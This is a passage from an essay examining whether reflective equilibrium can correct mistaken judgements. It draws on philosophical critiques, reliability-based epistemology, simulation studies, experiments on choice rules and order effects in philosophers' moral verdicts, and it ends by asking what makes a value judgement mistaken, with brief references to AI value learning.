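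The philosopher Edward Stein and others combine wide reflective equilibrium with deference to experts. According to Rysiew, the relevant equilibrium under this proposal is one that experts would reach after considering statistics and the scientific study of human reasoning. Its standards would exclude the gambler's fallacy. People need not count as highly rational by these standards, but the standards should not require more than people's limited time and memory allow.

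Stich was unimpressed by how well the wide version avoids counterexamples. To show that a bad rule is in wide equilibrium for someone, we would need to know what she would believe after thinking through her views on knowledge, language and the nature of the world, and nobody knows that. This makes it as hard for defenders of the theory to find a real case that supports it as for critics to find one that refutes it. Stich also argued that wide reflection could make matters worse, because many people are deeply attached to outlandish philosophical views. A gambler who believes that fate rewards patience could fit the gambler's fallacy into an elaborate and consistent picture of the world.

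T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, can accept that this might happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person may be well informed, search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the principles she reaches. When someone else's equilibrium differs from ours, we should find where we diverged, in our first judgements or in a later revision, and ask who made the better decision. The fatalist gambler is not a counterexample to Scanlon's view, because Scanlon never said that reaching equilibrium was enough. But he has given up Goodman's claim that agreement is all the justification anyone needs. To find out whether the gambler's rule is justified, we have to use our own judgement to assess his reasons.

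Other critics complain that the wide version accommodates so much that it has little content. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that many moral intuitions are emotional reactions left over from our evolutionary past and that moral theory should not rest on them. Defenders replied that people seeking wide equilibrium should consider his argument too. Singer called a method that can absorb any objection in this way "close to vacuous". The philosopher Joseph Raz complained that following the method just means having ordinary arguments about which theories and methods are good, so it is not a method of moral philosophy at all.

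Scanlon concedes most of this but says that the method still rules out declaring in advance that a certain class of judgements is justified on some other basis, or that a certain class of considered judgements must be left out. Many philosophers have wanted to do one or the other, so the method has opponents.

His answer shows that the method has content, but not that this content can correct errors. If the gambler gives up his rule, he does so because of what he has learned about dice and his own feelings. Wide equilibrium requires him to consider such things, along with the arguments for fate, but it gives him no way to tell good arguments from bad except by whether he finds them convincing.

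### Keeping bad judgements out

If people can carry their mistakes through reflective equilibrium, perhaps they should remove them at the beginning. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised this issue in 2010 with the example of someone convinced that killing people at random is morally required. His conviction may meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. If he then arranges his principles to fit this conviction, it is hard to believe that the result is justified.

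The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a modest rule, which would exclude judgements that contradict one another or rest on a factual mistake, from a more ambitious one, which would exclude every judgement that is unjustified to begin with. The modest rule would exclude the gambler's belief about sevens, which rests on a mistake about dice, but it might allow the conviction about killing, which a person can hold consistently and without any factual mistake. The ambitious rule excludes both, but it needs an account of which judgements are justified before the process starts, and reflective equilibrium was supposed to provide that account. Anyone who adopts the ambitious rule therefore accepts that agreement among beliefs is only part of what justifies them.

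Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reject these restrictions. They say we can work out what counts as good evidence, or even as consistency, only after considering the relevant theories, so a screening rule would decide in advance what reflection is meant to settle. The rule might also use standards that we would reject after reflection.

Rawls's rule against hesitant judgements shows how screening can go wrong. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with far-right commitments who also feels some attraction to equality and liberty, but has little confidence in those values and only a vague idea of what they involve. If he must discard every judgement he is unsure of, he will drop equality and liberty and keep the convictions they might have led him to question.

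This is a good argument against screening judgements for confidence, but a weaker one against screening them for truth. Someone who thinks a seven is due can learn that past rolls don't affect the next one without first having a complete theory of evidence. If he refuses to use that information until he has considered all the relevant theories, he will never use it, because nobody can consider them all. The defenders' argument is much stronger in ethics, where people disagree about which judgements are mistaken and no similar experiment can settle the matter. The conviction about random killing is an easy case only because nearly everyone already rejects it.

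### Scoring ways of reasoning by their results

By 1988 Stich had come to think that philosophers should not be trying to repair the definition of "justified". Suppose we found a definition that matched our use of the word perfectly, and our ways of reasoning met it. Suppose also that people in another culture reason quite differently and judge reasoning by different standards, which their reasoning meets as well as ours meets our own. Learning that each culture meets its own standards would not help us decide which way of reasoning to use.

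Stich's possible real example is Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo's study of the words that Yoruba speakers in West Africa use to assess beliefs. Dictionaries translate *mo* as "knowledge" and *gbagbo* as "belief", but Hallen and Sodipo argued that *mo* covers only what a person has witnessed. Most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge would not count as *mo*, since they infer it or hear it from others. Stich admits that evidence of this kind is hard to find and interpret. Later work by Nisbett and his colleagues, which Winther summarises, found large differences between East Asian and Western subjects in attention, perception and memory. People could differ in all of these and still agree about what makes a belief justified, so the findings support Stich's first supposition (that people reason differently) better than his second (that they have different standards).

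But Stich's argument does not depend on how many such cultures exist. The fact that we call some reasoning "justified" does not explain why we should care whether ours is. He says we should ask instead whether a way of reasoning gets us things we value, such as true beliefs, accurate predictions or happiness. The gambler's rule fails this test if he wants to win money, whatever his language or culture.

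This takes the checking further than Goodman did, but it still ends with something people accept. Stich agrees that the things we value may have no deeper justification, and that someone could value meeting their culture's standards of reasoning for its own sake. He says he has no argument that would persuade such a person.

In *Strategic Reliabilism*, Bishop and Trout (2008) turn the concern with results into a theory of good reasoning. They assess ways of reasoning rather than single beliefs, mainly by a reliability score, which is the proportion of true judgements a way of reasoning produces across the problems a person can expect to face. After ten throws of two dice without a seven, someone who follows the gambler's fallacy and predicts a seven will be right one time in six, while someone who predicts that the next throw won't be a seven will be right five times in six. Neither score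 depends on whether the person has reflected on the rule or accepts it.

Besides scoring highly, the method should work across a wide range of situations, take no more time than the reasoner has, and deal with questions that matter to her. These aims can conflict. For example, a woman's colour judgements might be right 98 per cent of the time in daylight and 70 per cent of the time under artificial light. If she makes 900 of her 1,000 judgements in daylight, her overall score is 95.2 per cent. She can raise it to 98 per cent by refusing to judge colours under artificial light, but that leaves 100 questions unanswered. Bishop and Trout weigh such gains in accuracy against the lost range and the extra effort of checking the light.

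The theory can also be used to give advice. People habitually underestimate how long their projects will take, because they add up the time for each step they imagine and leave out mishaps, none of which seems likely enough to include. The builders of the Sydney Opera House, for example, finished ten years late. Bishop and Trout recommend starting with how long similar projects have taken. Someone could reflect at length on her list of steps, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still be late, but she could see the risk by checking how long her own past projects took.

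Stich doubts that truth deserves this special place. He cites research by the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues, in which HIV patients with unrealistically optimistic beliefs coped better and their disease progressed more slowly. If good reasoning is whatever leads to good results, it seems these patients reasoned well. Bishop and Trout answer that a false belief can sometimes improve a person's life, and may then be preferable for moral or practical reasons, without being a product of good reasoning. They expect accurate beliefs to bring better results in most cases, as when a building stands because its engineers were right about the strength of the materials.

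### What if no outcome can be checked?

A reliability score needs correct answers to compare judgements with. Bishop and Trout specify that there must be a clear criterion of success when they discuss predicting which applicants will do well in graduate school. An admissions tutor can wait a few years and count how many predictions were correct, but Ruth can't learn from any later event whether she ought to repay her cousin's forgotten loan.

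Bishop and Trout consider a version of this objection, which they credit to the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg: their theory can assess reasoning only in the few tasks where such calculations are possible. They reply that rival theories are no easier to apply. For instance, it is extremely hard to tell whether a belief coheres with everything else a person believes. That is a fair reply to a coherentist, but it doesn't make Bishop and Trout's theory any easier for Ruth to apply.

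Consistency can provide part of a score when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose a man gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral cases, each worded in two ways, and the wording doesn't affect the right answer. If he changes his verdict in 40 cases, he must be wrong once in each, so at most 160 of his 200 verdicts are right and his reliability cannot be above 80 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a study in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, so some well-trained people would fail this test.

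The test sets an upper limit on his accuracy but gives little indication of how far below it he falls. If he gives the same verdict under both wordings in all 100 cases, he could be right every time or wrong every time. Consistency checks detect judgements that shift for no good reason, but they miss a systematic error that affects both verdicts equally.

We could instead trust a way of reasoning in ethics because it has a good record elsewhere. Someone who gathers the facts, considers both sides and corrects for her own interests will usually do better at medical diagnosis, and it seems reasonable to expect the same habits to help her make moral judgements about promises. But she has to assume that the two tasks are alike in the relevant way, and she has no score to check that assumption against. Or we could grade Ruth's verdicts against those of people with good moral judgement. We would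 then be relying on experts again, but without the independent successes we use to identify experts on dice.

### Do different starting points converge?

If people who began with very different judgements always ended up with the same ones, their agreement might partly make up for the missing outcomes. Nobody has watched a whole community reach reflective equilibrium, so philosophers used to have little evidence when they argued about whether judgements would converge, but some now simulate the process.

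Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published an influential model of reflective equilibrium in 2021. A simulated agent starts with a set of commitments, which are statements it accepts. The program finds a theory that fits them well, revises the commitments to fit the theory better, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. At each step it balances how much of the agent's view the theory explains, how simple the theory is, and how closely the commitments match the ones the agent began with. The modeller chooses the weight of each criterion. An agent will give up several commitments for one short principle if simplicity has a heavy weight, but it will keep them and accept a messier theory if the modeller gives more weight to its starting point.

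Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to study agreement. The process increased agreement between agents but did not lead to a single result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of its own. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even after adding numerous constraints on how the agents deliberate. The two findings are compatible. If 100 people with 100 different views end up with 30 views between them, they agree more than before but are still far from a common view.

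These results come from simulated agents and depend on how the modeller sets up the process. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, which tests the 2021 model and three variants on a large set of simulations, concludes that researchers have to choose a variant to suit the context, and it leaves some important questions about the models open. Real people also argue with one another, learn new facts and get tired, any of which might reduce or increase their disagreement. Even so, simulated agents can complete the procedure and still disagree, which makes it hard to assume that careful reflection must lead everyone to the same views.

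How much this matters depends on the question. If two people reach equilibrium with incompatible rules about dice, at least one of them is wrong, and they can throw the dice to find out who. If their rules are about promises, Freivogel would say that reflective equilibrium allows more than one justified view, and Scanlon also accepts that two conflicting views can be equally well justified. A critic would say that one of the two people has made a mistake that reflection failed to remove. The simulations cannot settle this disagreement, because they record only which commitments the agents end up with, not whether those commitments are true. Even complete convergence would not show that they are true, since experts agreed about the hot hand for decades and were wrong.

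## Do people give up their errors when they reflect?

A simulated agent can finish reflecting, but a real person who keeps an error may have stopped too soon or reached a stable view that is wrong. To find out which, some experimenters have only asked people to think again, while others have shown them that their answers conflict, argued with them or taught them a rule.

### Thinking again without help

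Someone who expects his favourite candidate to win an election may ask himself whether he has good evidence or is only hoping. The philosopher Kornblith (2019), in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, argues that people, including many philosophers, vastly overestimate how much checks like this improve the reliability of our beliefs, though he accepts that reflection sometimes helps.

Research on a well-known puzzle gives some support to his view. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. The psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer problems like this within a few seconds while remembering a pattern, and then answer again with as much time as they liked. Most people who were wrong the first time were wrong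 again, and most of those who ended up right had been right from the start.

Nearly everyone in such an experiment can add $1.10 and ten cents, so those who answered wrongly could have caught their mistake. They stopped too soon, but extra time helps them little, probably because they have no reason to doubt an answer that feels right.

### Showing people that they have broken their own rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people a reason to doubt their answers. They asked 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, about six rules of rational choice (axioms). For each rule, people could let the rule determine their choice between lotteries or choose for themselves, and they might be paid real money based on the result. People accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time. To check that people weren't just being obliging, the economists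 also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". People accepted these only about 10 per cent of the time.

The same people then chose among lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to make people break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule followed it no more often than those who hadn't. They broke it in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

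Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. People could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Ruth was in much the same position when her rule about promises conflicted with her judgement about the injured cyclist. Across 468 conflicts, people brought their choices into line with the rule 47 per cent of the time, gave up the rule 13 per cent of the time and changed nothing 37 per cent of the time. The results varied greatly from rule to rule:

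| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
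| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change which you choose | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which you choose | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Choose the lottery that gives better chances of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The last row shows a surprising result for stochastic dominance. People accepted this rule more often than any other, but 85 per cent of those who accepted it broke it at least once, and they corrected fewer of these choices than of the choices that broke other rules. An invented example shows how someone can break the rule without noticing. Of 100 lottery tickets, 90 pay $24 and ten pay $3. Lottery A raises five of the $3 tickets to $4, while lottery B cuts five of the $24 tickets to $22. Nobody who wants more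 money has a reason to choose B. But a person shown only the finished lotteries sees two good prizes and one poor one in B ($24, $22 and $3), and one good prize and two poor ones in A ($24, $4 and $3), so B can easily look better.

Some people may have left conflicts alone because they were tired. People changed nothing in 31 per cent of cases at their first opportunity to revise a given rule and in 40 per cent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

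People might also change a choice only because the screen tells them it breaks a rule. If so, they should be just as willing to change it to fit a silly rule that they have accepted. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, tested this by reanalysing Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, adjusting for how many conflicts each person had. Overall, people still changed their choices more often to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite. But when the rules were analysed one at a time, the difference was clear only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

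They conclude that people regard violations of these two rules as mistakes, and that there is no evidence of this for the other four. But the test was very weak for some of those four. So few people accepted the opposite of consistency that the laboratory data contain only seven conflicts with it.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had accepted this rule and then broken it changed an average of 21 per cent of the conflicting choices, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference is real, but people left most of the conflicting choices unchanged. About half of them had also accepted the opposite rule, so many had probably not understood what they were agreeing to.

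Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people on the independence rule in an online experiment. When people's choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31 per cent of the time. They changed their choices to fit the opposite rule just as often. Those who did worse than average on puzzles like the bat and ball changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the rule, while those who did better than average were about equally likely to do either. So people may have made some of the corrections out of deference to the rule on the screen. Or people who think carefully may find the independence rule easier to doubt, and some economists have doubted it too.

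### Arguing with people about a disputed rule

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put a problem to Leonard Savage, an American statistician whose theory of rational choice includes a close relative of independence called the sure-thing principle. One version of the problem uses 100 lottery tickets. You choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
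|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a certain million, then choose D over C because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for five million. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. By the sure-thing principle, those tickets should not affect either choice. The two choices are identical without them, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C.

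Savage broke his own principle when he first saw Allais's problem. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Allais thought that choosing A and D was perfectly reasonable.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested which of them ordinary people would side with. They gave 29 people a problem of this kind, showed them an argument against their choice and asked them to choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common response. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by answering carelessly.

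Bayle and colleagues cite two larger recent replications. In one, 147 people chose between lotteries for real money, read an argument against their choices and then chose again. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. The number of people breaking the principle therefore went from 60 to 61.

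Stich and Nisbett had only shaken a few people's confidence in the correct view of coins. In this experiment, about four people in nine changed sides in response to a short argument they were free to ignore. Hearing both sides might not have helped them agree. In another experiment, one of the same researchers gave some people both arguments and others only the one against their choices, and found no difference in how often they switched.

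Still, these people were not equally open to every conclusion. Some began with B and C, a combination that breaks the principle and that neither Savage nor Allais defends. Sixteen of them switched to choices that follow the principle, while only two people moved the other way. Argument seems to have led people to give up choices that nobody could justify while leaving them divided over those that experts dispute. We can't infer from this that a teacher could persuade people to accept the gambler's fallacy just as easily.

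Few researchers have studied whether people give up their errors when they reflect. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 on whether people break rules for choice under risk by mistake or on purpose.

### Teaching people a rule

Teaching has produced better results, at least for statistics. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave people a short lesson on the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples tend to reflect a population more closely than small ones. A café is far more likely to get a perfect score by luck from four reviews than from 400. After the lesson, people used statistical reasoning more often and better on a wide range of everyday problems. Others who learned the rule from worked examples of one kind of problem improved just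 as much on kinds they had not practised.

Fong and colleagues think that people already have a rough, intuitive version of this rule and that teaching can improve it. If so, the people in their experiments had much of what they needed to correct their errors but did not use it until somebody helped them.

Regression to the mean may also be easier to teach than Stich and Nisbett feared. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* gives the example of Catherine, who is disappointed when she returns to a restaurant where her excellent first meal was partly luck. According to the essay, people can learn to reason about such cases in laboratory sessions of less than an hour.

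Longer training can have large effects too, but the subject matters. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning, but training in chemistry did not. Psychologists and doctors have to work out whether a treatment helped or the patients would have recovered anyway, the question Uncle Rupert failed to ask about Dr Snapbone.

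Patricia Cheng and her colleagues found that a 40-hour lecture course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on Wason's card problem, the puzzle about hidden circles. Teaching has had some success with the Linda problem. Truong (2022) replicated an earlier finding that people who learn to picture the options as overlapping circles make fewer such errors and can apply the lesson to new problems. The benefit held even when Truong disguised the purpose of the training.

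### Philosophers and moral judgement

Although no experiment can show whether a moral judgement is correct, researchers can test whether it depends on something that ought not to matter, such as the order in which people read two cases. Professional philosophers spend years comparing cases with principles, so order might affect them less than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found effects of about the same size in both groups.

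*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) describes their larger follow-up experiment. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two acts on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In the first case, called Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it to a side track where it will kill one. For half of the participants, the other case was Push, in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.

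Most people think that pushing the hiker is worse than the act in Switch. But 24 per cent rated the two acts equally when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when Push came first. The researchers assigned the order at random, so at least one person in five would have answered differently about whether the two acts were equally bad if they had read the cases in the other order.

The researchers also asked half of the participants to reflect. These people had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. They spent about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case. Reflection affected their verdicts. Across all pairs of cases, 39 per cent of those who reflected rated the two acts equally, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. But the order of the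 cases affected those who reflected as much as it affected the rest.

The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew these cases, or who said they were experts on them or had settled opinions about them. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the acts equally when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. Their shift looks larger than other philosophers', but there were only 99 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

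The wording of a case had a stronger effect. Some participants read about a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. They chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes described by how many people would die, or answered a similar question about a nuclear accident. In the first problem they saw, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 79 per cent when they were described as deaths. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

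Other studies of philosophers have found similar problems. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' moral judgements, like other people's, depend on whether they imagine themselves or somebody else performing an act. The effect was about equally large in both groups but went in opposite directions. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz report in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) that experts' views on free will still vary with their personalities. A guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, says that later work has confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings.

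A bias in judgements about cases would be more serious if people then adjusted their principles to fit it. The 2012 experiment suggested that they do. Participants said whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62 per cent of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen Switch second. They had apparently fitted a principle to their judgements, as reflective equilibrium recommends, but the order of the cases had influenced those judgements. This result did not replicate in the larger experiment, where the figures were 59 and 62 per cent. So far there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' judgements about cases, but only mixed evidence that it affects their principles.

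The experiment also tested only modest reflection. A minute and a half is a long time for a survey question, but hardly enough to reach wide equilibrium. The researchers never showed participants that they would have answered differently if the cases had come in the other order. A philosopher who learned this might discount her verdict, just as a gambler can discount his feeling that a seven is due. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from these effects, but they have found no evidence that it does.

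### Were the answers wrong in the first place?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many supposed errors are sensible answers to a question the experimenter didn't mean to ask. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean something like "plausible, given the story". Someone who calls Linda a feminist bank teller may mean that this description fits the story better, which isn't a mistake about probability. Far fewer people make the error when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

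If Gigerenzer is right, some of the improvement from training on the Linda problem may come from people learning which question the experimenter meant. But his explanation doesn't cover every case, because some people still make the error when asked how many women fit each description, and doctors or investors who mean "probable" in the mathematical sense can make it too.

David Mandel offers a similar defence of the people who answered the disease problem. They may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600 will die". The certain option is then better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to prefer the gamble only when the problem is about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if this were the explanation, the wording should have the same effect in the second problem people see, but the effect was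 weaker there. They add that the wording also affected experts on framing, who presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

Errors on Wason's card problem are harder to explain away. Some people may take "every card with a circle on the left has one on the right" to mean also that every card with a circle on the right has one on the left. But they would then need to check all four cards, so someone who asks to see only the card with a circle on the left is wrong on either reading. Choosing a dominated lottery is also hard to explain away, because the prizes and probabilities are stated exactly and the person choosing has usually endorsed the rule that she breaks.

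Wording can't explain the effect of order on moral judgements, since both groups read the same two cases. People who read Push first might learn something important about Switch, perhaps that the man on the side track has as much claim to his life as the hiker. If so, those who read Switch first made a worse judgement about it because they didn't know something they needed to know. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect will say instead that reading Push first made people overlook a real difference between the two acts. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

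## What makes a judgement of value mistaken?

Anyone can show a gambler that a seven is not due by rolling two dice enough times, but nobody can run a similar test on the view that it is worse to push a hiker into a boxcar's path than to divert the boxcar. Stich and Nisbett's objection to reflective equilibrium depends on there being a rule that people accept on reflection but that is still wrong. If no judgement of value can be wrong in this way, then a person whose principles and verdicts agree has made no mistake, and the objection does not apply to ethics.

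So the objection needs some standard by which a sincere judgement of value can be wrong. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several, and the four that matter most here differ on where a system that learns values can stop checking.

| What decides whether a judgement is wrong | Example of a mistaken judgement | Where checking could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks | A whole society approves of slavery | At the facts, if anyone could consult them |
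| The person's own other judgements | She changes her verdict with the wording, and says that wording shouldn't matter | At a set of her judgements that no longer conflict |
| What she would judge if she knew more and reflected better | She asks for a box because she wrongly thinks it holds a diamond | At a judgement that nobody has actually made |
| Norms that people with different values could accept | She wants the law to ban her neighbours' religion | At an agreement among the people affected |

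### Facts that do not depend on us

Moral realists think we can be mistaken about value just as we can about dice. On their view, slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. A critic who can't check a judgement against the moral facts can still ask where it came from. If we learn that a man believes it is raining only because a hypnotist planted the belief, we stop treating his belief as evidence about the weather, though it may still be raining. Philosophers call this kind of argument debunking.

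In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) tries to debunk the judgement that pushing is worse. In his version, a runaway trolley replaces the boxcar, and the person pushed is a very large stranger on a footbridge. Most people say it would be wrong to push the stranger but right to divert the trolley with a switch. Many philosophers accept both verdicts and look for a principle that explains the difference, such as the rule that we must not use a person merely as a means. Singer answers with a variant in which the switch sends the trolley round a loop that leads back to the five people, but a very large man lying on the loop will stop it with his body. Throwing the switch uses this man as a means, yet most people still think it right.

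Singer thinks these philosophers are trying to justify a difference they should be explaining. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such cases. Cases of close-up violence produced more activity in areas linked to emotion than cases like the switch. The minority who approved of the violence took longer to answer and showed more activity in areas linked to reasoning. Singer infers that they felt the same aversion as everyone else and overcame it by reasoning, though he calls the results preliminary.

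Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of our history people lived in small groups and could only hurt one another at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Natural selection could have given us a strong aversion to doing that, but it has not had time to give us an aversion to throwing railway switches, which have existed for only a century or two. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago. He concludes that there is probably no morally relevant difference between the two acts, and that we ought to push the stranger.

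Singer admits that Greene's data cannot prove any moral view right or wrong without a moral argument. This matters more than he allows, because someone who thinks that pushing is worse can accept the whole history and say that natural selection happened to give us an aversion to something that really is especially bad. To rule this out, Singer needs the premise that closeness makes no moral difference. That premise is plausible, but it is a judgement of value for which brain scans provide no evidence.

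Singer's conclusion also depends on the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. He anticipates this reply, and says that evolution gave us concern for our relatives, partners and groups but hardly any for strangers as such, so it is unlikely to have produced the view that five strangers' deaths are worse than one. He compares that view to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and suggests that we may know it by reason.

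*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on how to choose values for AI, raises the worry that evolution can explain utilitarian judgements too, since people who help others tend to get help in return. Singer can fairly reply that this explains kindness to neighbours better than it explains concern for strangers who will never repay us. But his sum of deaths also depends on the judgement that a person's death is bad, which natural selection could easily have produced. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a judgement, he would have to give up that one too.

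On this standard, we aren't justified in stopping at any human judgement, because all of us could be wrong together. But a learner can access moral facts only through what people believe about them. Singer also stops at human judgements, though only at the few he thinks reason supports. A system built on his view would rely on those few and ignore most of what its raters felt.

### A person's own other judgements

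We can find some mistakes without knowing any moral facts, by checking whether a person's judgements are consistent with one another.

The best-known example is Tversky and Kahneman's Asian disease problem of 1981, the original of the disease problem that philosophers answered in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and there are two programmes to fight it. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved and another in terms of deaths:

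| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both rows describe the same choice. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, a third of the 600, so neither programme is expected to save more lives. No one in the experiment answered both versions. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 people in 100 (72 minus 22) would choose the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

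Suppose Ruth answers a question about saving lives differently when its wording changes. She sees her two answers side by side and says that the wording should make no difference. She now has to give up one of the answers, though nobody has told her anything about the value of human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that reflective equilibrium starts from judgements that may be unreliable, because they vary with factors that people themselves consider irrelevant. This objection is harder to avoid than Singer's because it does not depend on moral realism.

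It doesn't tell Ruth which answer to give up, though, and she might deny that she has made a mistake at all. Perhaps she thinks the two programmes are equally good, and the wording broke the tie as a coin toss might have. We can test this by improving the certain programme slightly, so that it saves 210 people and 390 die. If she thought the programmes were equally good before, she should now choose the certain one under either wording. If she still gambles when she reads about 390 deaths, she didn't think they were equally good.

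Another possibility is that Ruth cares about both saving somebody for certain and giving everyone a chance, but has no settled view about how much of one is worth how much of the other. Ten extra lives might not decide the matter for her. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people's values may be incommensurable in this way. A single score cannot represent such values, because any two options must either score differently or tie. If this is Ruth's situation, her answers followed the wording because she had not settled the question herself. She has not contradicted herself about which programme is better, but neither answer is much use as evidence of what she values.

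This standard works well for wording, because hardly anyone thinks that wording matters morally, but less well where people disagree about what is relevant. Singer thinks closeness is irrelevant, so he would be inconsistent if he condemned the push and approved of the switch. Someone who thinks closeness matters can consistently do both. Neuman wants AI systems to give reasons that hold up when the wording changes and when the people in a case exchange identities. This test would expose an employer who claims to treat everyone alike but condemns theft by immigrants and excuses it in natives. An employer who openly says that immigrants count for less would pass, because he considers the difference relevant.

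A person's inability to defend a judgement doesn't count against it either. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and are happy about it afterwards. Most people said at once that this was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding, remembered the contraception, then tried and dropped other reasons, and many ended by saying that they just knew. Singer takes this as evidence that such verdicts come from gut reactions, and he is probably right. But a person who keeps a verdict after running out of reasons has not contradicted herself. She treats it as basic, just as Singer treats Sidgwick's axiom.

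A learner that used this standard would stop where Ruth does, at a set of her judgements that agree with one another, and would stop at a different set for her neighbour.

### What a better-informed person would judge

Many philosophers have thought that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Theories of this kind are called ideal-adviser theories, because the better-informed version of a person acts as an adviser to the actual one. In a simple case from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. We can call his choice mistaken without any theory of value, because he would correct it himself if he looked in the boxes.

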